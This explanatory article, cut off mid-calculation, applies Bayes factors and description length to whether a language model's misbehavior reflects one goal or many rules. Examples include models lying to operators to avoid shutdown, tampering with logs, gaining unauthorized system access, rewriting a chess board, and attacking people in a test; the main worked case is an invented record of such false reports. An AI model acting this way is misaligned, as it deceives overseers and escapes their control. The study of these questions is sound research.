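# Bayesian model comparison and description length for judging whether an AI model's behavior reflects one goal or many local rules

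## One goal or many rules as explanations of a model's behavior

Bayesian model comparison is a statistical method for choosing between rival explanations of the same data. The analyst works out how probable the data were under each explanation and favors the one that made them more probable. In minimum description length, a related method from information theory, the better explanation is the one that allows a shorter complete description of the data. When an artificial intelligence (AI) model misbehaves in several different tests, both methods can help judge whether the failures share one source or each have their own.

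A language model might lie to an operator in one test and tamper with a log file in another. Both acts might serve a single goal, such as staying in operation. The goal hypothesis is that one goal, plus a way of choosing actions to reach it, accounts for the observed behavior. The rule hypothesis is that separate rules account for it, each with a response and a trigger, the condition under which the rule applies. For example, the model might have one habit of covering up mistakes when a manager sounds angry and another, unrelated habit of tampering with logs when the scene reads like a thriller.

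Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, drew much the same contrast in terms of how a mind is built in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* (2023). A "clean" system has a slot that holds the goal and an engine (knowledge of the world, skill at planning) that pursues whatever the slot contains. In a "messy" system, apparent aims emerge from "a tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics", some of which stop promoting the apparent goal when the inputs change slightly. Carlsmith thinks of this as a spectrum and suspects that humans sit somewhere in the middle. People can plan their way through an unfamiliar task, but they also grab a cookie as they pass the jar, without having decided to. Training probably pushes AI models both ways, since varied environments favor flexible planning, while the need for speed in a narrow range of environments favors local heuristics. A real model may well lie between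 the two hypotheses.

The choice between the hypotheses matters because they predict different behavior in untested situations. If one goal causes the failures, the model should misbehave wherever doing so would serve that goal, including in ways no test has yet caught, and training away one form of misconduct may leave the goal intact. If separate rules cause the failures, a developer can hope to fix each one individually, though some triggers may remain undiscovered.

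Such explanations already inform judgments about real incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July, the company had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. The September assessment identifies two tendencies: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, and it judged the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. That judgment would have been hard to defend if there had been evidence of one hidden goal behind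 all four incidents.

The company also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had caught one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, attempting an attack on real people during a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. What a model says about its own reasons is therefore weak evidence, and we have to rely more on its pattern of behavior across many situations.

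### The call for rival hypotheses

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Nim produced a string of sixteen signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Herb Terrace, the psychologist who ran the project, eventually considered a more mundane explanation than grammar: Nim might have learned only that a flurry of signs for things he liked brought the treat sooner. Terrace documented every interaction, and the records showed trainers unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Earlier researchers had never stated a null hypothesis, a mundane explanation that the data would have to rule out.

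Summerfield and colleagues see the same gap in many scheming studies, which report that models sometimes fall short of perfect behavior. Perfect behavior is a poor null hypothesis, because randomness in a model's outputs will produce lapses without any bad intent. One chess study's definition of "hacking" included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves. They do accept the study's claim about OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They also compare a model told both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down with a model that is told to recommend dessert A and also learns that dessert B is superior. Wavering between the two options has the same form in both cases, but nobody would treat it as evidence of a threat to humanity in the dessert case.

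They want researchers to state clearly the theory under test and to include control conditions that can exclude a plausible null hypothesis. They also invoke an older "principle of parsimony", by which one should not attribute behavior to complex cognitive processes when simpler explanations are available. The principle is not one of their formal recommendations, but it is a background reason for their caution about words like "knows" and "wants".

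*Scheming in the wild*, an April 2026 survey of real incidents, still lists a lack of hypotheses among the field's limitations, even after the first round of studies.

According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), some types of experiment have tended to produce anecdotes, when testing a theoretically motivated hypothesis would have been more informative. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) lists four mechanisms that can produce the same surface behavior: following ambiguous instructions, role-play, a trained heuristic such as "finish the task", and a genuine internal goal. Its example is the disputed case of shutdown resistance. One group reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow shutdown, but other researchers later traced much of this behavior to ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task.

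The "finish the task" item on that list is hard to classify because it could be either a reflex tied to particular cues or an aim that the model pursues by different means in different situations. If it is an aim, it belongs under the goal hypothesis, which allows the goal to be harmless and to come from the user's instructions.

A single lie refutes the claim that a model never lies, so testing claims like this requires no rival hypothesis. Explaining why the model lied does require comparing hypotheses, and parsimony seems to help with that.

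### Two meanings of "simpler"

Suppose a model gives false reports in six kinds of situation. A skeptic about AI goals will call six separate rules the simpler explanation, because it attributes no aims or plans to the model. Someone who suspects a goal will call the goal simpler, because it replaces six rules. Appealing to parsimony doesn't settle the disagreement, because the skeptic is counting mental attributions and the opponent is counting rules.

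Students of animal behavior have had this argument for more than a century. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan argued that researchers should never credit an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. The modern version, the principle of conservatism, ranks mental states by order. A dog's belief that there is a bone in the yard is a first-order state, while its belief that its owner sees it digging is a second-order state because it is about another mental state. If two explanations fit equally well, the principle favors the one with only lower-order states.

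In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober asks whether this principle follows from a sound general rule about simplicity. Comparing "at least first-order" with "at least second-order" cannot justify it. If every animal with second-order states also has first-order ones, the second hypothesis can never be more probable than the first, just as a basket cannot be more likely to hold at least two apples than at least one. That holds whatever the evidence, whereas Morgan thought that evidence could sometimes establish the higher faculty. One can instead compare hypotheses that exclude each other, "first-order only" and "first-order and second-order", and give the higher one a lower prior probability. Sober finds no justification for doing so. Nobody has counted how many species have each kind of mind, and no well-confirmed theory supplies the ranking.

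He turns instead to a criterion from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, the quantities estimated from the data. The penalty depends on k and is the same whether the parameters describe barriers or beliefs.

Sober applies this to experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one. The subordinate tended to go for a piece of food that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant, but a transparent barrier had no such effect. Other trials varied which animals were present when the food was put out. A second-order model covers all of this with two parameters: the probability that the subordinate takes the food if it believes the dominant did not see it, and the probability if it believes the dominant did.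 The competing first-order model has six parameters, two each for opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the dominant's presence. It will fit the data more closely, but it scores better only if it raises the log probability of the data by more than four, which with natural logarithms means making the data more than about 55 times as probable.

The explanation that attributes a richer mental life can therefore be the more parsimonious one, and whether its rival's extra parameters are justified depends on the data. Conservatism makes sense only when the higher-order model has all the lower-order model's parameters plus others, and fits no better.

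An animal with second-order beliefs also has first-order beliefs, so one might object that a fair parameter count should include both. Sober replies that a psychological model need not include everything an animal needs. Animals need energy, for example, but the model need not have parameters for digestion. His count does assume that the physical circumstances of the experiment determine what the animal believes. He makes this assumption because he sees no other way to estimate the parameters from behavior alone. The matching assumption for a language model, that the test situation determines what the model takes its goal to require, seems less secure.

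The argument applies fairly directly to AI models. A skeptic cannot show that a set of rules is the better explanation just by pointing out that it uses no mental terms. One goal is not automatically a better explanation than six rules either, because a goal hypothesis may leave a lot to adjust, including which goal the model has and how competently the model pursues it. Counting parameters is a coarse way to compare these explanations, since a rule with a short, natural trigger and a rule with a long list of exceptions might each count as one. Probabilities and code lengths allow finer comparisons.

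### From probabilities to bits

Summerfield and colleagues suggest that an experiment should ideally let researchers calculate the probability of the null hypothesis given the data. An ordinary significance test instead gives the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. To calculate the probability of the null hypothesis, researchers need a rival hypothesis and a prior probability for each.

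A coin example can show the steps. Someone tosses a coin twice and gets two heads. The coin is either fair or a trick coin with the same face on both sides, and nobody knew before the tosses which face a trick coin would have.

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in. Trick coins are rare, so let the prior odds be 10 to 1 in favor of a fair coin. The likelihood is the probability of the data once a hypothesis and all its settings are in place. For the fair coin it is ½ × ½ = ¼. The trick coin has an unknown setting: if both faces are heads the likelihood is 1, and if both are tails it is 0. To get one figure for the hypothesis as a whole, average over the settings and weight each by its prior. With both faces equally probable, that gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. This average is the marginal likelihood. In symbols, with D for the data, H for the hypothesis and θ for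 its unknown settings:

P(D | H) = Σ P(D | θ, H) × P(θ | H), summed over all values of θ

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods, here ½ to ¼, or 2 to 1 for the trick coin. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the data:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The posterior odds for the trick coin are 2 × 1/10 = 1/5, so the fair coin is still five times as probable, even though the tosses favor the trick coin. People arguing about AI goals often confuse which hypothesis the evidence favors with which is more probable overall. The forum post *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity* distinguishes the two. It expresses doubt that language models will come to pursue a goal that stays roughly consistent across situations. It also discusses deceptive alignment, which means behaving well in training for the sake of some other goal.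 There it invites readers to consider only the Bayes factor, by checking whether their observations are really much more probable if deceptive alignment is how AI works than if it is not.

The averaging step also penalizes flexible hypotheses. The trick-coin hypothesis put half its probability on two tails, which did not happen, and a hypothesis that spreads its probability over more settings can incur a much larger penalty.

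Code lengths express probabilities on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on a codeword of binary digits, or bits, for every possible outcome, and no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. The codeword 0 then uses up half of all possible strings, those that start with 0. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and a codeword of L bits uses up a share of 2^(−L). The shares cannot add up to more than 1. Probabilities add up to 1, so the sender can give each outcome a share equal to its probability p. Setting 2^(−L) = p gives L = −log₂ p. Peter Grünwald states in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004) that if the outcomes follow those probabilities, no other code is shorter on average.

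Two tosses of a fair coin have four equally probable results, which the codewords 00, 01, 10 and 11 describe in −log₂ ¼ = 2 bits each. Two tosses of the trick coin have only two possible results, so one bit is enough. This one-bit saving is equivalent to the Bayes factor of 2. Each further bit saved doubles the odds, so a 10-bit saving corresponds to odds of 1,024 to 1. Most probabilities give fractional lengths, and Grünwald ignores the rounding, which adds at most one bit over a whole data set.

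A two-part code first describes the hypothesis and then uses it to describe the data. Its total length is L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H). L(H) acts as a prior, so describing a hypothesis in 10 bits amounts to giving it a prior probability of 1 in 1,024. Grünwald identifies L(H) as the method's weak point, because the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and the result then depends on the reference language in which the analyst measures lengths.

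It also matters whether the analyst chooses the code before or after seeing the data. After seeing the data, anyone can design a code that describes the observed record in a single bit. If the analyst chose the code beforehand, the chance that it compresses a series of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. This bound no longer applies when an analyst writes the rules after reading the transcripts, unless the total description length includes the description of the rules.

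### An invented test record

This example uses an invented record, small enough to score by hand. In each run, a language model is partway through a long job when someone asks it about the work. An answer that conflicts with the job's logs counts as a false report. The record covers eight scenario types, which are kinds of test situations that researchers can run many times. Each type has 20 runs because language models choose their words partly at random.

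| Scenario type | Situation | Is someone about to stop the task? | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator is about to shut down the run | Yes | 18 of 20 |
| 2 | A manager is about to cancel the project | Yes | 18 of 20 |
| 3 | An auditor is about to suspend the work | Yes | 18 of 20 |
| 4 | A client is about to withdraw the job | Yes | 18 of 20 |
| 5 | An operator wants a routine progress note | No | 2 of 20 |
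| 6 | A manager wants a summary of costs | No | 2 of 20 |
| 7 | An auditor wants a list of changed files | No | 2 of 20 |
| 8 | A client wants a delivery date | No | 2 of 20 |

The goal hypothesis for this record is that the model has one goal, "keep the task from being stopped", and gives false reports when they serve it. The rule hypothesis is that the false reports come from separate rules, each with its own trigger, such as an operator announcing a shutdown or a client threatening to withdraw. The model gave a false report in 72 of the 80 runs where someone was about to stop the task, and in 8 of the 80 runs where nobody was.

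## Turning each explanation into predictions

Two explanations can be compared on the same data only if each assigns probabilities to the same actions in the same situations. For the invented record, each explanation must give the probability of a false report in each of the eight scenario types. The rule hypothesis does this almost directly, because a rule such as "if an operator announces a shutdown, give a false report" already specifies a situation and a response. It needs only an error rate and a default for cases in which no trigger applies. The goal "keep the task from being stopped" specifies only an outcome, so the analyst has to work out which answer to an operator's question would help bring it about.

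### What a goal needs before it predicts anything

A goal predicts actions only when combined with beliefs about the situation, a planner, and an error model, which describes how behavior departs from the planner's choice. In scenario type 1, an operator is about to shut down the run. The goal favors a false report only if the model believes that the shutdown is real, that a truthful report would cause it, and that the operator will believe the false one. A model with this goal could still answer truthfully if it took the scene for a simulation, or if its planner was too weak to notice that a false report would help. The error model has to allow for the 2 runs in 20 that went against the prediction, because a hypothesis that allows no errors gives the record a probability of zero.

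Inverse planning runs this chain backward, from actions to goals. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) sets out the forward version: a prior over goals, beliefs that the agent updates from what it observes, a choice of action given those beliefs and the goal, and the resulting change in the world. If the analyst knows the beliefs, Bayes' rule reduces to

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × the product, over all steps, of P(action | beliefs, goal)

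where ∝ means "is proportional to".

The analyst usually does not know the model's beliefs, and the same choice can point to different goals depending on what the model believed. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models read medical cases and either diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Leaving deferral aside, if a model diagnoses the illness while putting its probability at 20%, the choice makes sense only if the model counts a missed case as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. At 60%, the same choice is compatible with counting a false alarm as worse than a missed case. Yamin and colleagues asked each model separately for its probability, and their results changed little when they asked in other ways or added noise to the answers. Asking seems reasonable for a diagnosis, but a model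 that gives false reports to operators may also give false reports about its beliefs.

Another option is to read the model's beliefs from its internal activations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, to reconstruct the maze as the model represented it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. Many moves that seemed not to serve the goal may therefore have come from mistaken beliefs about the maze. Across all moves, though, the reconstructed maze predicted behavior slightly less well than the real one did, possibly because the reconstruction had to place the model and the goal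 on a single square each.

Sometimes a goal makes no prediction even when the beliefs are known. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that may or may not want cheese, in a maze that contains none. Every route is equally good, so random wandering fits the goal perfectly. Scenario types 5 to 8 of the invented record have the same problem, because nobody is about to stop the task and the goal gives no obvious reason to prefer a true report to a false one. If the hypothesis gives true and false reports a probability of ½ each, those 80 runs take 80 bits to encode. If it adds a default of truthful reporting with a 10% error rate, they take 37.5 bits. The default might follow from the goal, since somebody who discovers a needless lie might stop the task, but the analyst has to state it either way.

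The rule hypothesis needs the same default. With that default and a 10% error rate for both, the one-goal and four-rule hypotheses give each of the 160 runs the same probability, so we cannot choose between them from the runs alone. The comparison then depends on how many settings each hypothesis left open and how probable each was before the runs.

### Two models of error

The simpler error model uses a fixed chance ε of a non-optimal action. If k of the n available actions are equally good and best, each of them has probability (1 − ε)/k, and each of the others has ε/(n − k). The size of a mistake makes no difference. In the other common model, the softmax, the probability of an action rises with its value V:

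P(action) = exp(V(action)/β) / Σ exp(V(other)/β), summed over all available actions

Here β sets the amount of noise. When β is close to zero, the best action has a probability close to one, and when β is very large, all actions are about equally probable.

With two possible answers and the same stakes every time, the softmax and fixed-error models make identical predictions. A value gap of 2.2 times β gives the better answer a probability of 90%, as does a fixed error rate of 10%. When the stakes vary, the predictions differ. Halving the gap lowers the softmax probability to 75% and doubling it raises the probability to almost 99%, while the fixed-error model stays at 90%. The invented record has 18 false reports out of 20 in each of the four high-stakes scenario types, so it doesn't favor either model. If the count had risen from 12 when the interruption would cost a few minutes to 20 when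 it would erase a week's work, the softmax model would fit better.

The softmax and fixed-error models also make different predictions when more than one answer is suboptimal. Suppose a false report is best for the goal, an evasive answer is worse by 1 unit and a truthful one is worse by 5, with β equal to 1. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. A fixed-error model with the same total error rate gives the evasive and truthful answers about 14% each. One truthful answer then adds 7.7 bits to the description length under the softmax and 2.9 under the fixed-error model, so a few such runs could decide a comparison.

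Doubling both β and every value in the softmax leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish strong preferences acted on noisily from weak preferences acted on precisely. Yamin and colleagues therefore fix β at 1 and interpret only ratios, such as how many times worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm.

Both models treat errors as random slips by a planner that can always find the best action. Real planners also fail systematically. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) simulates an agent that searches for a plan only until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out the partial plan and then searches again. In one puzzle, the agent wants a blue gem and uses up a key on a door that brings it closer, not realizing it needed to collect two more keys first. An analyst who assumes perfect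 planning might conclude that the agent never wanted that gem.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) give the same warning about language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Their choice model allows for imprecise decisions, occasional lapses, a tendency to repeat the last action, discounting of later consequences, and planning only one step ahead. It estimates all of these together with the language model's preferences, so that a habit of repetition, for instance, isn't mistaken for a preference.

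*GRAIL* (Elhadad and Meneguzzi, 2026) learns from examples how an agent behaves when it pursues each candidate goal, instead of assuming that the agent plans optimally. When behavior was systematically biased, this raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. But a planner learned from examples can also pick up habits that a rule would otherwise have to explain, which is a drawback when comparing goals with rules.

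### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) puts the two kinds of explanation into a single calculation. It describes a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs, which corresponds to the rule hypothesis, and an agent by the function it optimizes, which corresponds to the goal hypothesis. The distinction depends on which description works better, regardless of the internal mechanism. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo reacts to each board without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

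Write x for everything the system observed and y for everything it did. The method then has four steps.

1. For each goal u, compute the probability π_u(y | x) that a planner with that goal, and some rate of error, would act as observed. Average over the goals with prior weights w_u: M_g = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x).
2. Do the same for devices d, with weights w_d: M_d = Σ w_d × d(y | x).
3. Give the two averages equal prior weight, ½ each.
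4. Apply Bayes' rule. The ½s cancel, which leaves P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g and M_d are marginal likelihoods, and their ratio is a Bayes factor.

The test bed was a gridworld, a small map of square cells, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four balloons colored red, green, blue and magenta. Each balloon corresponded to one possible goal, with a prior weight of ¼. For each goal, the planner computed the best moves from every cell. Orseau and colleagues used the fixed error model and averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1.

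A device in this world responds to its context, which consists of the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty, or one of the four balloons) and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four last moves make 24 contexts. A table that assigns one move to each context is one complete set of rules, and there are 4^24 such tables, about 280 trillion. The calculation avoids listing them by giving each context its own unknown probabilities for the four moves and averaging over those. The result has a simple form. When the triangle meets a context, the predicted probability of a move is

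(times it has made that move in this context + 1) / (times it has met this context + 4)

The first response to a new context therefore has probability ¼, and if the triangle keeps responding in the same way, the later ones have 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. Contexts that never come up add nothing to the code length. Suppose a 25-step run includes four contexts, six or seven times each, and the triangle always responds to a given context in the same way. Multiplying the probabilities and taking the negative natural logarithm gives a total code length of about 18 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

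The experimenters steered the triangle through different trajectories and scored each one as −ln M_d and −ln M_g, so lower is better.

| Behavior | Device score (nats) | Agent score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Heading straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a detour | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
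| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Exponentiating a difference in nats gives the odds. The straight run to the magenta balloon favors the agent description by 6.85 nats, or about 940 to 1. The detour favors it by 11.49 nats, or close to 100,000 to 1, even though the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. An inefficient pursuit can therefore be stronger evidence of a goal than a perfect one, if it is long and the target is hard to reach. Orseau and colleagues attribute the detour's higher odds to the difficulty of reaching the target.

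Circling favors the device description by hundreds of millions to one. Guessing blindly among four moves takes ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per step, which is 34.66 nats over 25 steps. The four goals predicted the circling worse than this. Wall-following also takes far fewer nats under the device description, though "avoid walls" was not on the list of goals.

For the random trajectory, the method gives the device description a probability of 92%, but random guessing would encode the 100 steps in only 138.63 nats, fewer than either description needs. If pure chance had been a third hypothesis with the same prior as the other two, it would have received about 95%. Chance is the mundane null hypothesis that Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to state. A comparison of goals with rules needs it too, because otherwise one of the two will get the higher probability even when neither predicts better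 than chance.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, since a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Orseau and colleagues already call their probability subjective, because it depends on the goals, contexts and priors that the observer assumes.

### From moves to transcripts

The two averages, the equal weights, and the requirement that both sides predict the same actions carry over to language models. Measuring how often a response occurs is easier, because researchers can run each type of scenario repeatedly instead of inferring the frequency from a single long trajectory. Each run can also count as one decision, as in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which treats a prompt as the situation and the whole completion as the action.

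But Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the 2018 method was tested only in small gridworlds. The triangle has four moves, while the number of possible replies to an operator is practically unlimited, so spreading an error rate evenly over them would be meaningless. Analysts have to sort replies into a few outcomes, such as "false report", "true report" and "refuses to answer", before they can derive predictions from either hypothesis.

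Some researchers avoid the sorting by restricting the choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models choose between pairs of tasks and then perform the ones they chose. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) restricts the answer to a single token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step. The model's internal scores for the options then translate into differences in value, much as in the softmax. Using these scores works less well for models that reason before they answer, because by the end of the reasoning the probability of the chosen token approaches 1 and no longer reflects the model's uncertainty. For this reason, Arghal and colleagues counted moves over repeated runs.

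Misconduct tests rarely give the model a fixed set of choices, so someone has to classify its behavior from the transcripts. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that this is now possible on a large scale. It collected 345,667 transcripts from 21 public benchmarks, converted them to a common format, and kept 27,803 from 80 models after filtering and sampling. Even after controlling for the task and for the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), behavior had a stable structure that depended on the model. Either a persistent goal or a persistent set of habits would produce this stability.

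*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn an agent's transcripts into sequences of symbols. It then learns a finite-state machine from them, which is a set of internal states with rules for moving between them. The paper tries this on an agent that probes computer systems for security weaknesses. The learned machine resembles the gridworld's context tables but also has a memory.

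Coding the outcomes also introduces errors. If a model departs from its goal in 5% of runs and the coder mislabels 5% of outcomes at random, the recorded error rate is 9.5%, nearly the 10% in the invented record. If the outcomes are loosely defined, an evasive "everything is on track" could count as a false report or as a refusal, and a coder who knows which hypothesis is under test may be tempted to choose the label that supports it. It is safest to define the outcomes before scoring and have someone who doesn't know what each hypothesis predicts assign the labels.

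One could skip the categories and ask a second language model how probable a reply would be for someone with a given goal and given beliefs. *AutoToM* (2025) does this, and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also uses a language model's likelihoods in place of an explicit planner. The method requires the second model to respond to evidence, which it may not do. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of candidate goals and part of an agent's action sequence. GPT-4o included the true goal among its top choices in 44% of problems when it saw a tenth of the actions and in 45% when it saw all of them, so if a model like it were the judge, its answers would mostly reflect its prior. GPT-5.4 improved from 47% to 79%, and the small open-weight GPT-OSS-20B from 67% to 97%.

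Beliefs are also harder to account for outside the gridworld. In the gridworld, the triangle's position was known and its map was accurate, so the planner required no guesses about beliefs. In a test of a language model, the relevant beliefs include whether the scene is real and whether anyone will check the logs.

### Fitting goals without a rival

Most later work on inferring goals looks for the goal that fits best and leaves out the rule hypothesis. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write less toxic text, so they knew its true objective. They then tried to recover that objective from pairs of completions, one from the trained model and one from the original. Many objectives fitted the same behavior, so they report a probability distribution over objectives, which narrowed as they added data. Their method assumes that the choices come from a single scoring function, so the narrowing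 cannot show that one exists.

Xu and Rivera do compare the goal explanation with a rival. They ask how much more probable a behavior is if someone picked an objective at random and optimized it than if someone picked the behavior itself at random. Their experiment with language models is less directly about goals. It tests whether a classifier can use a model's internal activations to tell whether training gave feedback on every token or only on a few.

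A more telling test is to predict behavior in a new kind of situation. Abels and colleagues had language models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, under 24 sets of instructions about what to value. Values estimated in one game helped to predict choices in the others, whereas values estimated from standard questionnaire-style choice tasks did so only inconsistently. We wouldn't expect rules tied to the details of one game to transfer in this way. But because the models were given their values in prompts, the study provides little evidence about goals that a model acquires in training.

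*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the device side. Its system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions, then weights them by Bayes' rule, with a fixed error rate and a preference for short code. ROTE predicted the next action better than *AutoToM*, which infers goals and beliefs, and this held for scripted agents, human players and language-model agents doing household chores in a simulator.

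That result doesn't rule out a goal, because a program can contain a planner. Some of the scripts that ROTE had to predict searched for the shortest path to a target. Human observers still did better than ROTE on goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In the household simulator, forcing the programs into strict finite-state form made predictions significantly worse. Orseau and colleagues had already noted that if a device can be any computer program, some devices consist of a planner plus a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the description length. The comparison can therefore distinguish a goal from rules only if the analyst limits what a rule may contain.

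Knowing an AI's goal may not be enough to predict its behavior in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome. They construct two internal models of the disease that both fit everything observed so far. Once patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, one internal model favors the first treatment and the other favors the second. The invented record has a similar problem. If a manager proposed to pause the job overnight, the goal "keep the task from being stopped" would predict a false report only if the model regards a pause as a stop, and none of the 160 runs provides evidence about whether it does.

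## Bayes factors and the penalty on flexible explanations

One goal and four rules give the invented record the same probability when they share a default and a 10% error rate. A Bayes factor can still distinguish them because it penalizes a hypothesis for allowing outcomes that did not occur, as with the trick coin. Separate rules could fit almost any record, since each scenario type could trigger false reports at any frequency or not at all. This flexibility adds bits to the description length even when the rules fit perfectly.

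### The Occam factor

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, asks what rule produces the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. "Add 4" fits them exactly, but so does a cubic formula that would continue with −19.9 and 1043.8. Fit alone therefore gives no reason to prefer "add 4".

The difference appears once each kind of rule has a prior over its own numbers. An "add n" rule needs a first number and a step. If each could be any whole number from −50 to 50, there are 101 × 101 possible pairs, and only one produces the sequence, so the probability of the data is about 1 in 10,000. The cubic rule needs a first number and three fractions, and MacKay allows each fraction a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. A few ways of writing the fractions give the right sequence, but the probability is still only 2.5 in a trillion. The data are therefore about forty million times more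 probable under "add n", and MacKay gets this result without giving simple rules a higher prior.

For a setting that can vary continuously, MacKay gives an approximation:

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

The Occam factor is roughly the share of a setting's prior range that still fits the data. If about a sixth of the range remains, the factor is 1/6, a penalty of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. The factors for independent settings multiply, so their penalties in bits add. A setting that the data do not constrain has a factor of 1 and adds no penalty, so counting settings can overstate the total.

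Occam factors also penalize explanations that rely on coincidences. In another of MacKay's examples, a picture shows a tree trunk with part of a box visible on each side, and both parts have the same height and color. There might be one box behind the tree or two. Two boxes would have to match in height (1 chance in 20) and color (1 in 16), and each would need an edge hidden behind the trunk (about 1 in 2 each). Together, these probabilities give odds of roughly 1,000 to 1 in favor of a single box. The invented record contains a similar coincidence, since behavior in each of the eight scenario types departs from the goal's prediction in exactly 2 of 20 runs.

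### Averaging over an unknown rate

Suppose that a model gives false reports at some rate θ in one scenario type. A particular sequence of n runs with k false reports then has probability θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k). If θ is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, the average over θ is

P(sequence) = 1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, k))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs contain the false reports.

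Calculus gives this result directly, but we can also derive it without calculus. We can pick a random point θ between 0 and 1, then pick n more points in the same way, one for each run, and count a run as a false report if its point lands to the left of θ. This happens with probability θ, as it should. All n + 1 points come from the same distribution, so the first point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the left-to-right order. The number of false reports is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n, and each total has probability 1/(n + 1). A total of k can occur in C(n, k) equally likely orders, so each order has probability 1/((n + 1)C(n, k)).

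Tewari's Cambridge lecture *Discrete Binary Distributions* (2025) applies the same average to a coin that lands heads twice in ten tosses. A fair coin gives the sequence a probability of 1/1,024. A bent coin with an unknown rate of heads gives it 1/(11 × 45) = 1/495, so the data favor the bent coin by about 2 to 1. Using only the best-fitting rate, 20% heads, would have raised the ratio to nearly 7 to 1. Averaging removes most of that advantage because it includes rates such as 60% and 95%, which predict these tosses badly.

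The formula also has a sequential form. Before each run, predict a false report with probability

(false reports so far + 1) / (runs so far + 2)

and multiply the probabilities of what actually happened. This is the two-outcome version of the prediction that Orseau and colleagues used for the triangle's moves. As MacKay points out, the marginal likelihood measures how well a hypothesis predicted all the data "starting from scratch". A hypothesis with an unknown rate predicts poorly until it has learned the rate, and one with eight unknown rates has to learn eight times.

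### Scoring the invented record

Consider first a hypothesis with a single rate of false reports for all 160 runs, whatever the situation. The record has 80 false reports, so its length is

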